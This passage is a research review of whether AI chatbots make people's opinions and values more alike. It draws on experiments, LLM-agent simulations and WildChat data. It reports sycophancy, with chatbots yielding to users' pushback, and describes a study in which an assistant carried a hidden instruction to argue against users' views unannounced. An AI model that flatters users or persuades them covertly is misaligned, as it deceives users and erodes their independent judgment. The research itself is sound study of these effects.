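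Across 28,800 responses, six chatbots advised going ahead with a plan about 70 percent of the time when it already existed and 34 percent when it was new. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, writes that the models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course. That figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a recommendation divided by the chance of none). The frequency of the recommendation roughly doubled. Only 6.2 percent of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, so users would have gained little by switching. Responses about recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of a preference for existing plans, and the evidence on cars was tentative.

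This shared preference could preserve differences between some populations. Suppose one country's turbines already pause for birds and another's don't. A chatbot that defends existing policy will advise the first country's citizens to keep the pause and the second's not to adopt it. Its advice would favour agreement within each country but maintain the difference between them, which is the opposite of what a fixed adviser does in Friedkin and Johnsen's model. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) notes that the chatbots take regional patterns into account.

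PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments with moral dilemmas in which several models preferred inaction over action more strongly than people do. Unlike people's answers, the models' answers also depended on whether the question was worded so that "yes" or "no" meant acting. Two users with the same dilemma could therefore receive different advice because of wording unrelated to their values.

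Different models don't always take the same position. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), researchers tracked models' stances on a scale from 1 to 5 as the models discussed and debated propositions with one another. Some pairs of roles moved toward the middle, but each model tended to settle at its own level. For instance, Grok 4.1 remained more supportive of the propositions, while Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint.

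### Answers that move toward the user

The strongest reason to doubt the second premise is that assistants move toward the views of the people they talk to. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 US adults and gave each a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. One group read a statement against their own view and could search the web. The other two groups debated with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. In one of these, the chatbot also received the participant's demographic details, self-description and earlier opinions. The researchers had told the chatbot to start on the opposite side from the participant. The table gives the average size of the change in position, regardless of direction, on a five-point scale.

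| Group | Change in the person's position | Change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debated with the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated with the personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated with a chatbot changed their position only slightly more than people who read a statement, and the differences were not statistically significant. The chatbot's position changed much more. The gap between participant and chatbot fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7, and in most conversations where it narrowed, the chatbot moved more than the participant did. On average, the chatbot ended closer to neutral but did not switch sides. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but greatly underestimated by how much.

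The design makes accommodation look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The largest possible distance on the scale is 4 points, so a chatbot that starts 3.5 points from the user has little room to move except towards the user. Part of the change may also have been a return to the position GPT-4o would have taken without its instructions. If we take the figures at face value, the chatbot covered 34 to 42 percent of the distance to the user. Accommodation of this size would weaken convergence but not prevent it. In the earlier model of an assistant that partly repeats its user's view, with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the gap between isolated groups would settle at 0.77 to 0.79 of its original size, compared with 0.68 for a fixed adviser.

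Newer models still tend to agree with users. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) reported in November that chatbots still give in on climate questions when users push back. But assistants also influence users in ways other than agreeing with them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people talked aloud with a language model, and their opinions shifted in one direction on average compared with a control group, even when the model had no instruction to take a side. An assistant that only agreed with everyone would tend to strengthen views on both sides. Agreement could still explain the shift if most participants already leaned that way, but the researchers judge the overall pattern to be more complex than simple sycophancy would produce.

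### The same reasons for different conclusions

An assistant can give people different advice for the same reasons. It might support one person's plan to take a job in another city and another person's plan to stay, and give personal growth as the main reason both times. The replies in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were similar, which is consistent with this.

Kim and colleagues gave models a human contributor's main argument, an anonymized biography and a description of the tone, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective, so the conclusion was fixed in advance and differed from essay to essay. This guidance made the supporting arguments only somewhat more varied. Without it, 9.1 percent of the models' supporting arguments were unique among essays that shared a main argument, compared with 41.0 percent of the human writers'. The models tended to repeat general, hedged reasons,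 while the human writers used more concrete, topic-specific ones. An assistant that defends whatever its user believes may therefore still give everyone on the same side the same justification.

Different verdicts can even be a sign that values have converged. Suppose two people each have a job offer in another city. Each gives growth a weight w and their relationship a weight 1−w, and moves if

w × (gain in growth) − (1−w) × (cost to the relationship)

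is above zero. For the first person the gain is 8 and the cost 3, and for the second the gain is 3 and the cost 8. Now suppose that an assistant brings both people to a weight of 0.6 on growth.

| | First person's weight on growth | First person's decision | Second person's weight on growth | Second person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3 | Move (+0.3) | 0.8 | Move (+0.8) |
| After | 0.6 | Move (+3.6) | 0.6 | Stay (−1.4) |

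Two people might make the same decision although they care about different things. After using the assistant, they might have identical priorities but make different decisions because their circumstances differ. Researchers who compared only their decisions would conclude that the assistant had made them less alike, even though their priorities had become more alike.

On a single question, such as whether the turbines should pause, an assistant that gives way to its users on the verdict protects existing differences of opinion. Its effect on their values depends on which considerations it raises and how much weight it gives each one when they conflict. The evidence of sameness is fairly strong for the considerations, because Kim and colleagues compared five rival models with human writers. It is weaker for the weights, because Chen and colleagues had no human choices to compare with and presented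 each dilemma without a user who might argue back. A direct test would give several assistants the same dilemma from users with opposite leanings and record separately what each assistant recommends and how it ranks the values at stake.

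## How far conversations move people, and whether they end up closer together

Randomized experiments can test the argument's third premise, that people move toward the assistant's answer. The results depend strongly on whether researchers leave the assistant at its default behavior or instruct it to argue for a position, and on whether they assign the topic. Most do assign one, although people who use an assistant for their own purposes may never raise that topic.

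### Policy discussions with ordinary assistants

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested what assistants do by default, with no instruction to persuade anyone. Each of 4,088 US participants got one of 12 topics, such as taxes, voting rules, emissions targets or how chatbots should behave. Participants rated proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The study used 65 proposals in all, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average, while a control group talked to the same models about travel.

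Deliberative polls had already covered the same proposals. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, debates in small groups and questions experts. Average opinion on a proposal tended to move in the same direction after a conversation with a model as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so the effect came from discussing the topic rather than from merely answering the questions twice or using a chatbot. The researchers found no reliable differences between the six models' effects on opinion, which supports the argument's first premise.

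The spread fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by 0.10 to 0.11 after conversations with the models. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03).

The increase in the spread of ratings from before the discussion to after it was statistically significant (p < 0.01). But ratings might have spread out anyway, for instance because people had thought more about the proposals by the time they rated them again. Comparing the increase with the change in the control group, which didn't discuss the topic, gave p = 0.07. This means that if discussion had no effect on the spread, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so the experiment doesn't establish that assistants drive people apart.

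It is better evidence against convergence. If the spread rose more in the discussion group than in the control group, a p-value of 0.07 implies a 95 percent confidence interval that extends below zero by only about a tenth of the estimated difference, which would be hard to reconcile with a substantial narrowing.

How can average opinion move in a consistent direction while the spread grows? Part of the answer is that people on both sides moved the same way. The resemblance to the polls held within each party and among people with different initial attitudes, which looks more like a common shift than a pull toward one point. People also differ in how they respond. Suppose a conversation moves everyone a share β of the way toward a common position, and also moves each person by a random amount with a standard deviation of v. If the spread was σ before, the new spread σ′ satisfies

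σ′² = (1−β)²σ² + v²

With σ = 3 and β = 0.05, the pull alone would reduce the spread to 2.85. If v is 1.2, the spread rises to 3.09. These illustrative values show that the spread can rise even when there is a weak pull toward the assistant. Repeated conversations wouldn't necessarily reduce the spread either. If every later conversation had the same two effects and people had no attachment to their original convictions, the spread would settle at v/√(1−(1−β)²), which is 3.8 for v = 1.2 and 1.9 for v = 0.6. The earlier models leave out this randomness, so they make convergence look more certain than it is.

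Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the contrast with the polls, since an AI model's replies may match what users want to hear more than a human opponent's do, but their analysis doesn't test this. Another possible reason is that participants in a poll hear each other. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, conversation among members produces all of the convergence within a well-mixed group, and a private chat with an assistant doesn't include any conversation with other members.

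### Value priorities during and after a decision

Rahman and colleagues measured values instead of opinions. Their 200 participants wrote advice on three dilemmas and completed a short form of Schwartz's questionnaire after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. The researchers instructed the assistants to help participants think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values.

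The main outcome was the balance between personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement) and social focus (conservation and self-transcendence). Compared with people who read the summary, those who talked with an assistant moved toward personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement, and people's concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. By the third dilemma, the difference from the readers was between −0.06 and +0.08 points. Talking took nearly four minutes longer than reading, so some of the shift may have come from the extra time spent thinking.

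The researchers measured spread as the distance between each person's profile and the average profile of the others in the same condition. Right after the conversations, they detected no narrowing of whole profiles. The spread in direction (the relative weight of people's values) had if anything grown relative to the readers (p = 0.037, one test among several). By the third dilemma, its change since the start was about the same in both groups. The spread in magnitude (how pronounced people's preferences are) had by then narrowed, relative to the readers, by 39 percent of its initial size. The average had moved and returned before any narrowing appeared, so measuring only the average, or only once, would have missed part of what happened.

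With 50 people in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only a change of about a quarter or more in the spread of whole profiles, so it could have missed a smaller convergence. Participants' written advice also did not become detectably more alike, even though they reused words and ideas from their own conversation more than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

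### Assistants with instructions to moderate people's views

Assistants can bring people closer together when instructed to. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked 811 US adults how much support the next administration should give Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (none) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). People at the midpoint, which meant keeping support at its current level, did not take part. About half of the participants then talked for up to six minutes with a version of GPT-4o that was given their answer, fact-checked arguments for each direction, and instructions to move them to the midpoint. The control group talked to a version instructed to validate their existing views.

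Compared with the control group, people who talked to the moderating chatbot ended 0.39 points closer to the midpoint, about a fifth of their original distance from it. The gap between liberals and conservatives fell from 1.86 to 1.58 points. Liberals' average dropped by 0.17 and conservatives' rose by 0.11, so the overall average barely changed. *DeliberationBench* found the opposite pattern, in which the averages moved but the gap between the parties remained.

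Of those who talked to the moderating chatbot, 62 percent gave the same answer as before and a third moved closer to the midpoint, compared with 9 percent of the control group. If the additional movers account for the whole effect, they each moved about one and a half points. The average of a fifth therefore combines a minority who changed their minds considerably with a majority who didn't move, some of whom were at the ends of the scale.

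The control group gives some evidence about sycophancy. Its chatbot confirmed everyone's opinion, and the gap between liberals and conservatives barely changed, from 1.80 to 1.84 points. That fits the model in which an assistant that mirrors its users leaves isolated groups as far apart as they were.

Walter ran a second experiment, on immigration, to test whether conversation moves people more than the arguments alone. Some participants talked to the moderating chatbot, some talked to a person who would earn a bonus for moderating their view, and some read the arguments as plain text. On average, people moved about 10 percent closer to the midpoint, with no significant difference between the three methods. Participants enjoyed the chatbot most, but enjoyment did not predict how far they moved. Jiang, Guo and colleagues also found that debating GPT-4o had little advantage over reading a statement.

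In another pair of experiments, reported in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel asked 1,035 US adults for their positions on Ukraine, gun regulation, the budget deficit and energy policy. A chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini then argued against some participants' most extreme position, while a control group talked to it about firefighters. Extremity, measured as distance from the middle of an 11-point scale, fell by d = 0.27 to 0.28 more among people who heard counterarguments than in the control group. There was no detectable difference between a blunt chatbot and one that acknowledged the other view and asked questions. The result depends on combining the two experiments, since the first alone showed no significant difference, and the researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

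Without a control group, comparing answers before and after the conversations would have greatly exaggerated the effect. Across all participants, including those who talked about firefighters, extremity fell by 0.55 points in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. The counterarguments account for only about 0.3 points of the fall among the people who heard them. Much of the rest is probably regression toward the mean. If you pick out each person's most extreme answer and ask again, the second answer tends to be milder. Any study that selects people for strong views will show some apparent convergence for this reason.

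The chatbot's manner did affect people's willingness to talk with someone who disagreed with them, which was higher among those who talked to the version that listened than among those who talked to the blunt version (d = 0.29). In the models, contact between groups narrows the gap between them even without an assistant, so if people acted on this willingness, it could matter as much as the change in their opinions.

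### Eight weeks with an assistant that argued unannounced

In these experiments, people heard arguments only because the researchers had arranged it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people choose their own topics. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

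For 1,422 participants, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the user's existing opinion on universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. The assistant was told to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted in naturally. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction for the same eight weeks. At the end, one of those groups (632 people) had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

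| Shift toward the side the assistant argued for | Eight weeks of unannounced argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The one-point change in support for the payment could easily be due to chance, and the shift of 0.034 standard deviations is barely distinguishable from zero.

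The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in that group never encountered it. The study's design increased even this limited exposure. The researchers had picked a policy that touches on jobs, money and automation, and they paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. When only a third of the group had encountered the subject after five weeks, they added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The assistant would have had fewer chances to mention other policies. Immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04 percent.

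The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the gap between the hidden instruction and the overt conversation. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who heard an argument, still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. A passing remark influences people less than a debate does, and the sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Repetition didn't make up for this. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for such remarks heard more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third but moved no further.

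### What arguing against each side reveals about convergence

The assistant with the hidden instruction always argued against its user's position. It tried to make supporters of basic income less supportive and opponents more so, so any success would bring the two groups closer together.

The earlier model, in which the assistant repeats a share κ of the user's view, can represent this with a negative κ. At κ = −1, the assistant's answer is as far from its position a as the user's opinion is, but on the opposite side. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the gap between isolated groups then settles at 0.52 of its original size, compared with 0.68 for a fixed adviser. The design therefore favored convergence more than an assistant with a single leaning would.

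The hidden instruction brought the two camps only slightly closer. It moved opponents by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022, narrowing the gap between their averages by about 0.08. The overt conversation moved opponents by 0.22 and supporters by 0.42, narrowing the gap by 0.64. An assistant can evidently narrow a disagreement considerably when it argues openly with both sides, but very few people will ask theirs to do that.

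These results don't settle the effect of many small value-laden answers, partly because all three groups used the same models for eight weeks. Any ordinary leaning in those models, such as putting personal growth before care for others, affected all three groups. Subtracting one group's result from another's removes that shared influence, so the experiment measures only what the hidden instruction added to the effect of using an assistant.

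Value-laden answers also come up in more conversations than any one policy does. Advice about a job, a move or a family quarrel can favour one value over another without mentioning politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, far more than basic income alone would. That figure doesn't count personal dilemmas. When someone asks for advice, the order and emphasis of the considerations are part of the answer they wanted, not an aside in a conversation about something else.

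On the other hand, emphasising a value influences people less than arguing for it, and an assistant may emphasise different values in different conversations. Users may also resist influence they notice. Participants whose assistant had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A leaning shared by all the major assistants would be harder to notice, because users would see no difference when they switched between them.

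### Whether one person's shifts last and add up

The argument's fourth premise depends on how long these effects last, and the measured durations differ widely. The shift in value priorities had largely disappeared by the next task in the same half-hour session. The moderation of views on Ukraine was still statistically significant about a month later, when Walter sent participants a follow-up survey that looked unrelated, and 70 percent of them replied.

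Velez and colleagues tracked one effect for longer. In a pilot, they assigned 4,423 people a conversation about social media. The assistant argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the others a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero, about nine weeks after the researchers withdrew the instructions. They cancelled a planned second survey on basic income because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect of the overt conversation lasted.

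Changes in opinion may last longer than changes in priorities because a conversation can give people new information. In Walter's second experiment, people who said they had learned something new tended to moderate their opinions more, although this is only a correlation. A shift in priorities may instead depend on what a person is thinking about at the time, as Rahman and colleagues argue, and that changes with the next task.

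Whether fading effects add up depends on how often people return. If each conversation shifts an opinion by s and a share r of the total shift survives until the next one, the total just after a conversation approaches

s / (1−r)

The pilot's figures suggest that about half of an effect survives four weeks. At that rate, someone who had a similar conversation every four weeks would build up to twice the effect of one conversation, and someone who had one every week would build up to about six times the effect. Someone who had one every six months would have almost no build-up. A shift that disappears by the next task does not accumulate, however often the person asks for advice.

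The formula gives the tenth conversation the same effect as the first. The eight-week experiment provides little support for that. Across seven weekly surveys, the estimated effect of the hidden instruction stayed between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear upward trend. But most participants heard the argument so rarely that the experiment can't show what repeating a full conversation every week would do.

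### How the effects compare with the models' reliance

The closest experimental measure of reliance (β in the models) is how far people move divided by how far they started from the position the assistant argued for. For basic income, that starting distance has to be assumed, and 2.5 points on the five-point scale seems reasonable for people who hear the case against their own view.

| What people experienced | Movement in points | Distance in points | Implied β |
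|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation that argued for the midpoint on Ukraine | 0.39 | about 2 | 0.20 |
| One conversation that challenged a person's most extreme view | about 0.3 | 4.1, to the midpoint | 0.07 |
| One overt conversation about basic income | 0.49 | 2.5 (assumed) | 0.20 |
| Eight weeks of unannounced argument about basic income | 0.05 | 2.5 (assumed) | 0.02 |

The value β = 0.2 in most of the earlier examples therefore matches a conversation in which an assistant openly argues for a position on the question at issue. When an assistant argues for a position in ordinary use without saying so, β is about a tenth as large. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model with λ = 0.3, a fixed adviser with β = 0.02 would narrow the gap between isolated groups to 96% of its original size, compared with 68% for β = 0.2.

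Even these values may be too high for the models, which apply β in every round. Someone who discusses a policy with an assistant once, then hears about it from friends and the news for a year, gives the assistant a much smaller share of their attention than that one conversation suggests. Someone who takes every hard decision to an assistant gives it a much larger share than any one conversation suggests.

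*DeliberationBench* doesn't give a value of β directly, because the models had no assigned position to measure distance from. A pull of 0.2 toward a common position, with no other effect, would have cut a standard deviation of 3 points to 2.4, but the observed standard deviation rose. To offset a pull that strong, the random part of the changes in people's ratings would need a standard deviation of nearly 2 points. Ratings changed by an average of only 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on those about AI, in either direction. Unless a few people made very large changes, the default pull toward any shared position was considerably weaker than 0.2.

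## Evidence from groups and whole populations

The experiments described so far followed one person at a time. In a population, each person's shift also reaches other people, who may pass it on, resist it or cancel it out, so the argument's fourth premise needs evidence about groups as well as individuals. There is less evidence about groups, and much of it comes from simulations that use language models in place of people.

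### Human groups with and without a centre

Friedkin and Johnsen tested their rule on small laboratory groups. Each member privately recorded an opinion on a dilemma, discussed it with the others and then recorded a final opinion. Members also divided a set of chips to show how much each of the others had influenced them, which supplied the weights for the rule. The final opinions were close to the rule's predictions, and groups did not always reach agreement. But members reported the weights after the discussion, so the test shows that the rule can describe a finished discussion, which is easier than forecasting one.

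In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) placed 1,360 people in online groups of 40 and asked them for numerical estimates, such as the calories in a meal. In the networked groups, people saw the average answer of their contacts and could revise their own. When everyone had the same number of contacts, estimates grew more alike and the group's average became more accurate, because people with poor estimates tended to revise more. When one person had far more contacts than the rest, the average moved toward that person's estimate, whether or not this made it more accurate.

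This agrees with the models of a fixed adviser. A central source influences where a connected group ends up, but the group's members become more alike even without one. But a central person is only a rough stand-in for an assistant. The central participants saw other people's answers and could revise their own, while an assistant keeps its leaning until its developer changes it, and in the models a fixed leaning gives it more influence. The questions also had correct answers, and people probably give up a guess about calories more easily than a value.

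Banisch and Shamon tested a model in which people exchange arguments instead of positions. In the model, a person's opinion is the balance of the arguments they accept, and they accept an argument more readily if it supports what they already think. In a 2017 survey experiment, 1,078 people in Germany rated six ways of generating electricity. Each then read seven arguments for and seven against one of the six, and rated it again. The researchers used the changes in ratings to estimate how strongly people's existing views biased their response to the arguments.

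They then simulated 500 people who took some arguments from each other and some from an outside source that always supplied both sides equally, trying 936 combinations of bias and outside influence. The simulated opinions matched the real ones best when peers and the outside source had about equal influence, and the bias in the best matches was consistent with the estimate from individual changes in opinion. Few models of opinion have been tested successfully against both individual changes and the distribution of opinion across a population. But the same respondents supplied both sets of data, and a model that reproduces the distribution at one moment may still be wrong about how it arose.

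The outside source in these simulations resembles an assistant that gives everyone the same balanced overview. When people got their arguments mostly from each other, the population often ended in an extreme, one-sided consensus. A strong balanced source prevented this. Opinions instead spread out around the middle if people's bias was weak, and split into two camps if it was strong. At some levels of bias, people reached consensus without the balanced information but split into two camps with it. People who all receive the same balanced answer can therefore stay far apart if they pick out the arguments that suit their views. This may partly explain why ordinary assistants did not narrow the spread of opinion in *DeliberationBench*, though the experiment did not test it.

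### Language models in place of people

Simulating a population with language models costs much less than recruiting one. Researchers give each copy of a model a character and an opinion, let the copies exchange messages, and score what they write.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted Friedkin and Johnsen's rule to such discussions. Five copies of the same model, each with a different starting stance, discussed a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds. The table shows stubbornness (λ), converted from the paper's estimates of susceptibility. The last column applies the earlier formula for a fixed adviser, with β = 0.2, to populations with the same stubbornness.

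| Model that plays the people | Estimated stubbornness (λ) | Error of the fitted rule | Gap left between isolated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 0.02 | 1.65 | 0.10 |

These simulations would predict that a dominant assistant leaves half of the gap between isolated groups or a tenth of it, depending on which company's model played the public. The low stubbornness also comes partly from the instructions, which told the models in every round to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions, and this is close to telling them to average.

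The structure of a network can strongly affect how opinions change in one model and have no effect in another. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 copies of a small model debate whether a ship stays the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Half started in strong agreement and half in strong disagreement. The researchers varied homophily, from networks that link only opponents to networks that link only the like-minded. Copies of Llama 3.2 moved quickly toward mild agreement when the two sides mixed, and more slowly as homophily rose. Copies of Gemma 3 stayed at about 50 percent on each side in every network. But when the researchers made a small change to the instructions, telling each copy what its neighbours thought, Gemma's opinions began to move as well.

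Some of the convergence in these simulations doesn't come from interaction. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 characters, all played by the same model, ten rounds to discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or the direction of politics. They also ran the same characters alone, with each one rereading only its own last message before writing a new one. The variance in the characters' positions fell by 44 percent on average when they were alone, nearly all of it in the first rewrite. In groups it fell by 70 to 86 percent, depending on the network, and in 98 of 108 runs the group ended with less variance than the same characters alone.

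Slightly more than half of the variance that the groups lost would therefore have disappeared without any discussion, as the model drifted from its assigned characters toward its own habits. People surely don't lose nearly half of their differences by restating an opinion ten times. The groups also tended to end at an extreme instead of a compromise, and in 53 runs every character that still took a side took the same one. The groups reached complete consensus in 12 of the 36 runs with Mistral, 9 with Llama and none with Qwen. Fadel and colleagues state that their findings concern language models, not people.

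In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) added an assistant that the simulated people could consult. Language models played both the people and the assistant in 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements. Each discussion lasted seven rounds, and the simulated people remembered their last four exchanges. The researchers compared a group's average rating on a five-point scale with that of a group that had no assistant.

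An assistant instructed to be neutral changed the average by 0.069 points in mixed groups and by 0.123 in groups of similar people. This fits the result, derived from Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, that a shared adviser matters most where people rarely hear from outsiders. In mixed groups, an assistant that disagreed with its users had more effect if it had information about their background (0.211 points) than if it had no information about them (0.123). But the researchers recorded only the size of each difference, not its direction. Chance differences between two sets of discussions also count as influence on this measure, so some of the smaller figures may be noise. The researchers also reported no results on the spread of opinion within groups. Grisold and Schneider suggest that a neutral assistant weakens echo chambers, but showing this would require evidence on both direction and spread.

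The three models gave broadly similar results for which kinds of assistant had more influence, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.96. Their results for which statements people would change their minds about were much less similar, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.38.

When two models give different answers under identical conditions, at most one can be right about people, and researchers would need human data to tell which, if either. Those data would also answer the question more directly than the simulation. Agreement between models is only modest support, because models trained on similar text may share tendencies that people don't have, such as the drift that Fadel and colleagues measured. Simulations of this kind can help researchers find conditions worth testing on people, such as whether a group is mixed or homogeneous, but they can't show how much a human population would converge.

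### The lock-in hypothesis

If assistants and users influence each other on a large scale, records of real conversations might show it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes and stays dominant, while the alternatives become marginal or disappear. They hypothesize that the feedback loop between people and assistants will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

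In their formal model, double counting causes this. Many users estimate the same unknown quantity, each using repeated noisy measurements and the assistant's estimate. The assistant learns from all the users' estimates, but each user treats its answer as independent evidence, so users mistake their own earlier beliefs, repeated by the assistant, for confirmation.

Suppose there are n users. Let p be the confidence that a person's own measurements justify, which grows steadily as measurements accumulate. Let u be the trust that users place in the assistant's stated confidence, and v the trust that the assistant places in each user's, where 1 means taking it at face value. Total confidence then develops as

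user(t+1) = p(t+1) + u × assistant(t)

assistant(t+1) = p(t+1) + nv × user(t)

Each time confidence passes from the users to the assistant and back, it is multiplied by nuv. With 100 users and u = v = 0.09, that factor is 0.81, so only 12 percent of the original confidence remains after ten round trips. New measurements outweigh it, and everyone approaches the truth. With u = v = 0.12, the factor is 1.44, and after ten round trips the confidence is 38 times its original size. It soon overwhelms new measurements, because their effect only adds up while the recirculated confidence multiplies, so errors in the earliest measurements become permanent. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs approach the truth with certainty when nuv is below 1 and almost surely never do when it is above 1.

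The threshold is very easy to cross in a large population only if the assistant adds up its users' confidence. If it instead gave each of n users a weight of 1/n, as in an average, the factor would be just u, and lock-in would require people to trust the assistant's judgment more than their own. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. They also name forces outside the model that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities that assistants acquire without human data.

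The theorem concerns error more than lost diversity. All the users measure the same quantity, so they would eventually agree even without the assistant, and the loop determines whether they agree on the truth. On a question of values, there may be nothing to measure. In that case, there is no stream of evidence to correct people and no standard by which their agreement counts as false.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, which consulted an "authority" that summarized their beliefs. On all four topics, the copies converged near one end of the scale. This simulation has the same weakness as the others, and some of the convergence may be drift that isolated characters also show.

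### Conversations before and after a model update

The more distinctive evidence comes from WildChat, a public record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year on a free website. Qiu and colleagues extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts near the root and specific ones on the outer branches. Their main measure of diversity is high when two concepts drawn at random from users' messages usually sit on distant branches. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

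They first found that, among value-laden concepts, diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. They then looked at the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If new versions have absorbed beliefs that earlier versions influenced, diversity should begin to fall faster at each switch. Most other influences, such as the arrival of new users, change gradually and shouldn't suddenly alter the trend on those dates.

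On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches, but the evidence from the other measures was weaker. At the later of the two GPT-3.5 switches, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. When the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and allowed for differences between individuals, all six measures pointed to a fall after updates, but only two of the results were significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

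Even a clear bend would have several possible causes. A new version differs from the old one in its training data, abilities, style and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people ask on the day of the switch. Some people may also have moved demanding work from one model to the other, which Qiu and colleagues consider a partial explanation for the opposite trends in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They are not yet certain why the drops occur and call for randomized experiments.

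Another difficulty is that the measure records which subjects come up in people's messages, not what people think about them. If users began to ask more about abortion and less about other moral questions, measured diversity would fall even if they disagreed about abortion as much as ever. People could also raise many different subjects and take the same view on each. The WildChat results are therefore a reason to investigate the loop, but they don't show that anyone's values converged.

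### Whether similar writing means similar values

The best-supported finding of sameness concerns what people produce with AI. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who used AI for creative work and found that the work became more alike in meaning across users. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an effect of d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from AI-assisted work would be higher than one from unassisted work about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI made no difference. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, reviewed 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found a considerably larger loss in the diversity of ideas (g = −0.86, on a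 nearly identical scale), so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

The first review examined convergence in creative output, such as ideas and designs, as the researchers told PsyPost in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, although its title refers to thinking. Someone can save effort by accepting an assistant's plot for a short story without giving up anything they believe in, but the same person might reject a suggestion to put their career before their family. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people likewise reused an assistant's wording without any immediate, detectable narrowing of their values.

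Similar writing could still lead to similar values indirectly. People judge what is normal partly from what others write, so if they read the same few ideas everywhere, they may think that few others exist. To test this, researchers would have to measure readers' values as well as the variety of texts.

### A newspaper's estimate of the pull toward the centre

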